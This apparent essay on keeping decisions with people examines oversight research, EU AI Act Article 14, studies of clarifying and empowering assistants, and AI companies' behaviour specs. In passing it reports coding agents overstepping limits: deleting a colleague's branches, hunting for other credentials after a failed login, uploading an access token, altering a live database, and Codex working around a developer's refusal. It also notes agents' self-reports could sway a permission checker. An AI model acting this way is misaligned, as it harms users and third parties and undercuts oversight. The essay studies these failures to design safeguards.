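Demands for human accountability can also protect the system from criticism. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. She compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

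One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. When a light in the control room went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the early blame fell on the operators. Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions for which automation had given them little practice. The crew made serious errors, but Elish argues that "pilot error" leaves out how the system's design helped to produce them.

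A doctor who must approve the output of a system like MAI-DxO could be in a similar position. A lawyer can ask why they didn't use their professional judgement if they accept a wrong answer, or why they ignored a system with a far better record if they overrule a right one.

These grounds do not excuse every operator. Clinical officers in the Kenyan trial received mostly sound warnings, had the authority to act on them and still left many problems partly unresolved. What a person could have known and done determines both whether they had any real control and whether it is fair to blame them.

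Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) makes a related criticism of rules that let governments use algorithms, for instance to assess people accused of crimes, on condition that a human oversees them. According to Green, most research suggests that people can't reliably correct an algorithm's errors and biases, so a rule that assumes they can gives everyone a false sense of security. A faulty system looks acceptable because a human is nominally in charge, and the officials who bought it and the company that sold it face less pressure to justify it.

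The evidence from medicine mostly supports the first claim, with exceptions such as the Swedish screening trial. The second claim is more about politics than psychology and is harder to test. The two claims don't imply that governments should drop the human and keep the algorithm. Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that using one is appropriate at all and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight, and then submit its case to public review. This puts the burden of proof on the people who chose the system, which seems right because they can still decide not to use it, while an overworked official with a queue of cases usually can't.

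### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence, relies heavily on human oversight. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who qualifies for public benefits. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the risk, the context and the system's degree of autonomy. As far as is appropriate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

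- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

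The list covers both the power to refuse and the understanding needed to use it, which is much more than putting someone "in the loop". An employer who gives a clerk 30 seconds per case and punishes disagreement would have trouble arguing that the clerk has the required authority. The maker also has some responsibility for whether oversight can work, which partly answers Elish's worry about the operator taking all the blame.

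The provision on automation bias is weaker. Being aware of a bias doesn't protect someone from it. Qazi and colleagues tested doctors who had AI training, and planted errors still misled them. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. Regulators and courts could read "effectively" as requiring evidence that overseers notice mistakes in practice. If they accept a training certificate and a stop button instead, Green's criticism will apply fully to the Act.

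They will not have to choose for some time, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's high-risk duties. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most of the uses that the Act lists, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Ordinary coding agents and writing assistants generally fall outside Article 14, so how much control their users have will depend mainly on how companies design these tools.

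## Which assistant behaviours keep the decision with the person?

Companies that design coding agents have to decide how an agent should handle a vague instruction, and that choice matters a great deal for a request like "Clean up old branches", the one from Anthropic's incident log. Suppose the programmer who types it has 14 old branches on their own computer, and all the work in them is already in the project's main version. Nine more are on the team's shared server. The work in seven of those is also in the main version, but the other two hold the only copy of a colleague's unfinished work.

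| Assistant | Reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | "Done. I deleted 23 old branches." | The colleague's work is gone, and the programmer doesn't know |
| Asks about everything | "How many months count as old? Do you mean this computer or the server? Should I delete login-fix? Should I delete new-menu?" and so on for every branch | Nothing is lost yet, but after 20 questions the programmer may be saying yes without reading |
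| Asks only about the irreversible step | "I deleted 14 branches from this computer. Their work is all in the main version, and here is the list in case you want any back. Nine more are on the shared server. Two of them hold Priya's unfinished work, which I couldn't restore. Should I delete the other seven, all nine or none?" | The programmer makes one decision and knows what depends on it |

For the last reply, the agent has to check what each branch contains before it can ask a useful question, and it can get this wrong. Anthropic's list of causes of dangerous actions includes an agent mistaking a shared branch for its own. Claude Code's automated permission checker is also stricter than this reply. Under its rules, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch, so the checker might block even the 14 harmless deletions.

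OpenAI (2025) described a similar mistake in an earlier version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. A user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI advised that the assistant work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask about those where appropriate.

At least seven behaviours could help to leave decisions with the user, but researchers have tested some of them much more than others.

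| Behaviour | Evidence that it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask when a choice matters and the user's wish is unclear | Tested with people, mainly for satisfaction and time | Needless questions |
| Offer real alternatives with their trade-offs | Inferred | More to read and compare |
| Complete only what the user has already settled | Tested with 18 programmers | Little help for someone who is stuck |
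| Give hints before solutions to people who want to learn | Tested with students | Slower work |
| Deliver work in pieces small enough to check | Mostly inferred | Interruptions |
| Report what was changed and assumed | Partly tested | More to read, and the report may be wrong |
| Treat permission as limited to what the user granted | Tested on recorded actions | Some harmless steps blocked |

### Asking when it matters

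Language models often guess because their usual training rewards each reply separately, and a complete answer built on guesses tends to look more helpful than a question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, rewarded a reply for what it led to later in the conversation. For each possible reply, another language model played the user for the next few turns. The method then scored the whole conversation:

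score = task success − a penalty for length + a rating for interactivity

Task success measured how close the result came to the simulated user's goal, which was hidden from the assistant. A third model rated interactivity. The assistant learned to prefer the replies with the highest average scores.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The ordinary model wrote one immediately, but it also converted the text to lower case and removed punctuation and common words without being asked. CollabLLM first asked which method to use and how to handle errors. A judge that saw only the first reply rated the finished function higher. The questions scored higher when the next two or three turns were included, because they led to a function that worked.

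In simulations, CollabLLM did 18.5% better on average, in relative terms, than the best comparison model. It solved 13% of coding problems rather than 11%, and 16.5% of maths problems rather than 12.5%.

The researchers then had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the ordinary model, the same model instructed to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Compared with the ordinary model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. By the paper's figures, people took about 6% longer with the instructed model than with the ordinary one, and one person complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". Training a model to judge when to ask therefore seems to work better than just telling it to ask.

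These measures don't show who made the decisions. One participant liked CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of". The participant may have made more deliberate choices as a result, or the assistant may have set the agenda, as autocomplete seemed to do for people writing about standardised tests.

CollabLLM also asked more needless questions. On a set of questions it wasn't trained on, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the model it was built from, but also on 28% of the clear ones, compared with 10%. If a needless clarifying question is as bad as a missing one, CollabLLM does better only when more than about a third of the questions are ambiguous. That threshold would be lower if guessing wrong were worse than asking needlessly, as Horvitz's thresholds imply.

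CollabLLM's simulated users may have contributed to this problem. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. For one copy, the simulated user was a general model told to act as a user, as in CollabLLM. For another, it was a model trained on messages real people had sent to chatbots. When 283 people compared the results, the first copy beat the original assistant 51% of the time, which is no detectable gain, and the second beat it 58% of the time.

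Models playing the role of users tend to be cooperative and clear, while real people skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get frustrated. An assistant trained with simulated users who never lose patience may learn that asking questions has almost no downside. The result doesn't overturn CollabLLM's study with people, which used a larger model and a different reward. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes simulated users that also evaluate each of the assistant's replies from the user's point of view. If those evaluations resembled real people's, they could penalise a tiresome question as soon as the assistant asked it.

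### Offering real alternatives

A question gives the user a real choice only if the answers differ in ways that matter to them. If an agent had asked the tennis club's secretary to choose between "localStorage" and "a hosted database", the secretary would probably have picked at random. It would be better to ask whether the secretary wants a free page whose bookings stay on one device, or a shared calendar that needs an account with an outside service.

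The case for disclosing important trade-offs is mostly inferred. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes to measure whether assistants preserve people's agency, and would count an assistant as failing if it finished the task but hid such a trade-off. It recommends separate measures instead of a single score, which makes sense because an assistant could explain its choices well and still make them hard to reverse.

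More options don't always help. Radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses followed GPT-4's wrong top suggestion more often than those who saw one, although the mistakes weren't all on the same cases. One writer in the study by Wu, Galley and colleagues disliked the ordinary model because "it kept coming up with different options". Two options with clearly different consequences are probably more useful than five variations on one idea, but this needs testing.

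### Completing only what is settled

An assistant can also leave choices to the user without asking questions. Ellis, Myers and colleagues trained a copilot called Empower to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a choice to make (*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, 2025).

Empowerment here means how much a person's actions influence what happens later. The researchers define it as the mutual information between what the programmer writes next and the future text of the program, that is, how much knowing one tells you about the other. This can't be larger than the entropy, or unpredictability, of what the programmer writes next:

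I(next text; future text) ≤ H(next text)

A coding copilot can type the next line for the programmer when anyone could guess it, because typing such a line gives the programmer almost no influence over the program.

To train the copilot, the researchers cut finished programs at random points. A language model estimated the probability of the text that followed, up to each possible length, and the copilot learned to suggest the longest stretch whose probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80%. The model gives 95% to the rest of a line that opens a file, 88% to that plus the next line, which reads the records, and 30% to both plus code that sorts the records by date. The copilot learns to suggest the code that opens the file and reads the records, and to leave the sorting to the programmer.

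In tests where another language model played the programmer, Empower raised the success rate on hard coding problems by an average of 192% over copilots trained to make suggestions of other lengths. In a study with 18 people, each person worked on a problem alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes each with Empower and an untrained copilot that could suggest up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. Fourteen preferred Empower. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other copilot, and people accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%.

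The study doesn't show that stopping at choices caused the preference, because Empower had also been trained on programming problems and the other copilot hadn't. People deleted fewer characters from each suggestion they accepted from Empower (9.6 compared with 12.9), but its suggestions were only about half as long, so they may have deleted a larger share. The study also used a much lower threshold than the simulation, about 6% instead of 80%, because people in a pilot tended to prefer it. A stretch of code can have a low probability just because its variable names are hard to guess, but at this threshold Empower was clearly suggesting more than near-certain code.

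A more serious problem is that predictable text isn't always text the user has decided on. If most small booking pages save data in the browser, a model may assign that choice a high probability and make it for a secretary who needs a shared calendar. The method estimates what programmers typically write, not what this user has decided. The programs that stood in for human writing also came from a language model, Google's Gemma 3.

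Empower stops at every choice, which also suits people who know what they want, but someone exploring an unfamiliar library needs the most help at those points.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticizes the usual measure of empowerment for ignoring people's goals and the limits of their reasoning, and for considering only one person at a time. It proposes a measure that combines the power of many people. Considering more than one person matters in the branch example, where deleting everything on the server would do exactly what the programmer asked but destroy a colleague's work.

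### Hints, smaller pieces and plain reports

Of these three behaviours, giving hints is the best supported by evidence. In the trial by Bastani and colleagues, students who practised mathematics with a hint-giving version of GPT-4 avoided most of the harm that ordinary GPT-4 did to their later exam results. Hints take longer, so they are worthwhile only if the person wants to be able to do the work alone.

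The evidence for delivering work in smaller pieces is weaker. Writers felt more ownership of their essays when the assistant suggested sentences instead of paragraphs, but the essays were slightly worse. Programmers sometimes couldn't judge a single suggested line because it depended on code that didn't exist yet. These results suggest dividing work by decision instead of by length. For example, an agent building the booking page could write the whole layout, then stop before choosing where to save the bookings. None of the experiments described here compared this arrangement with delivering all the work at once.

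A plain report might have helped the secretary even after the agent had chosen. Programmers who used Aporia, which asks design questions and keeps a list of the answers, wrote fewer false descriptions of their programs than those who used Claude Code. We can't tell whether the questions or the list caused the difference.

Users have reason to be cautious about an agent's account of its own work. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the permission checker so that they can't lead it to approve something dangerous. The checker also did worse when it could read those explanations and the output of the agent's tools. A person reading "I removed some unused files" faces the same risk, so the agent's report should include a list of changes that ordinary software produces from the files.

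An assistant can also report what it is taking into account. *Mixed-Initiative Context* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Contextify, a chat program that displays the conversation as a map. Users can exclude an abandoned idea so that it no longer affects later answers. The program may suggest a reorganisation, but nothing changes until the user approves it. The disadvantage is that users have one more thing to manage.

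### Permission that stays limited

A user who approves a goal has not approved every way of reaching it. The permission checker treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It also treats "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order. Anthropic has logged incidents that show why these rules are needed. One agent couldn't log in to a service, so it searched for other passwords and access keys without asking. Another, told to "cancel my job", found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to someone else.

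The checker blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. After a block, the agent tries a safer approach, and the user takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. The checker rarely interrupts ordinary work, but it also misses some dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a pull request doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history, though a careful human reader could also misread it that way.

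### How often assistants behave this way

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 models on six behaviours that support human agency, meaning a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately through action. An OpenAI model wrote and filtered the test messages, leaving 500 for each behaviour. Another, o3, graded each reply by deducting points from ten. For example, when a student asked for guidance, a reply lost seven points for giving the final answer and four for asking no guiding questions.

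| Behaviour | Average score | Results for particular models or companies |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | 24.2% | GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude 4.1 Opus: 62–81%; 12 older models: under 10% |
| Avoid manipulating the user's values | 42.1% | Meta 56.2%, xAI 52.0%, Anthropic 25.1% |
| Correct misinformation | 39.6% | xAI 50.6% |
| Defer important decisions to the user | 39.2% | Anthropic 59.5%, Google 42.5%, Meta 30.3%, OpenAI 26.1%, xAI 17.8% |
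| Encourage learning | 33.5% | Claude 4.1 Opus 62.0%, GPT-5 42.9% |
| Maintain social boundaries | 33.0% | Claude 3.5 Haiku 93.5%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.7% |

Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation. The tests for value manipulation gave the user an unusual priority, such as a love of palindromes, and a decision where that priority conflicted with a conventional one, such as money. A model lost points if it steered the user towards the conventional priority. In the tests on learning, models typically explained the subject and then gave the answer, even though the student had asked them not to.

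The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current assistants. They show that newer models don't reliably do better on every behaviour. Clarifying questions became much more common, but Anthropic's models became much less likely to refuse a role such as the user's partner or financial adviser. Small changes to a message can also weaken a behaviour. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67% on clarifying questions, but almost any addition to the message, including a limit on the length of the reply, lowered its score.

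The clarifying-question scores need particular care because every message in that test lacked crucial information, so an assistant that asked questions about everything could do very well. A test of whether assistants leave the right decisions to people would also need to include clear requests, like the test in which CollabLLM asked needless questions.

People also disagree about what supports agency. When 468 people graded 900 of the replies, each person's scores agreed only weakly with the average of everyone else's (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). The o3 grades agreed more closely with the average (0.58). Sturgeon and colleagues advise companies not to treat the scores as targets. They measured replies to single messages and did not test whether anyone ended up with more control.

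### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they want

In October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec around five main values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

According to a Model Spec passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model may point out that someone could regret sending an angry email, and help them think it over. But it should not treat its prediction of what they might eventually choose as "a decision the user has already made". Mowshowitz sums up OpenAI's position as warning people about a bad idea and then letting them go ahead.

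This is a good principle for the user's own affairs, for the same reason that a prediction can't replace the choice of a patient who can speak. The Spec also says the model shouldn't get round a prohibition indirectly or by delegating the forbidden step. That addresses the developer's worry about Codex, which carried on in another way after the developer refused its requests.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on judgement. Anthropic says it wrote the document mainly for Claude, to explain the values it wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character with the Spec's rules of action. Users can more easily check whether a model has followed a rule, but explaining the reasons may help a model handle cases nobody foresaw. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, complains that Anthropic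 reveals little in the constitution about how it uses the document in training, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge the document's effect.

Neither document guarantees that a model will behave as described. OpenAI said that its current models don't fully meet the new Spec and that it was exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters report. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) had already presented an OpenAI test suite that measures how well models follow the Spec, but a company that grades its own models against its own document still needs outside checks. Anthropic's incident log is useful evidence because it comes from real work. Besides the branch deletion, it records an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computer cluster and another that tried to change a live database.

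### Speed, tiredness and paternalism

Many people prefer a fast assistant to one that consults them, and students preferred an agent even when they knew they understood its code less well. But asking can also save time, because wrong guesses have to be repaired. If a question takes 20 seconds and repairing a wrong guess takes ten minutes, asking is faster on average whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above one in 30. CollabLLM's users finished sooner even though it asked them questions. When a step can't be reversed, asking is justified at a much lower chance of error.

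The complaint that questions are tiring is a good reason not to ask about everything. An assistant should remember earlier answers, find out what it can for itself, and combine related choices into one question. CollabLLM didn't always do this, and one participant had to repeat information they had already given. The agent in the branch example needs only one question because it checked the branches first and didn't need to ask about the reversible deletions.

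The objection that hints are paternalistic is harder to answer. A programmer who asks for a finished function and gets a hint loses some control over how they spend their time. They may already know the material or not want to learn it. Hints support control when the person has said they want to learn, as the students in HumanAgencyBench had. Otherwise, an assistant can give the answer and offer to explain it.

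HumanAgencyBench may sometimes reward paternalism. In its tests of important decisions, users say they will act on whatever the model recommends, and often give a reason for wanting it to choose, such as stress. Most models expressed hesitation but then made a recommendation, and lost points for it. That penalty is reasonable if the model knows almost nothing about the person, but people regularly ask friends and doctors what they would do. If the model explains what its recommendation depends on, the person can question its reasoning and still reject the advice. If it refuses to answer, they may have to make the same decision with less help.

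### Letting users choose

Settings could resolve some of this disagreement. A student could choose hints, a busy programmer could choose finished code, and both could require the assistant to ask before deleting anything. The assistant wouldn't have to guess which kind of help each person valued.

People have to choose settings before they know what will happen. In Yan's experiment, most people's rules told the agent to ask, and they then approved most of the overreach they saw. People's wishes also change with the situation. A student who chose hints in September may switch to full answers the night before a deadline, and it isn't obvious which choice the assistant should respect. Refusing to switch would overrule the student, but if the assistant switches at once, the setting does little to protect the student's learning. A short delay that the student agreed to in advance might be a fair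 compromise, but it would need testing.

Convenience can also lead people to give an assistant more control than they intended. Anthropic found that many Claude Code users had created standing permissions broad enough to let the agent run any code. When someone turns on the automated permission checker, Claude Code suspends these rules, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would run without being checked. This overrides the users' choice, though probably few of them had thought it through.

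Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's new Model Spec now lets users explicitly override the rule about controlling and communicating side effects. That is reasonable when the effects fall only on the user. The programmer with the old branches can tell an agent never to ask before deleting their own work, but they can't consent for the colleague whose two branches are on the server.
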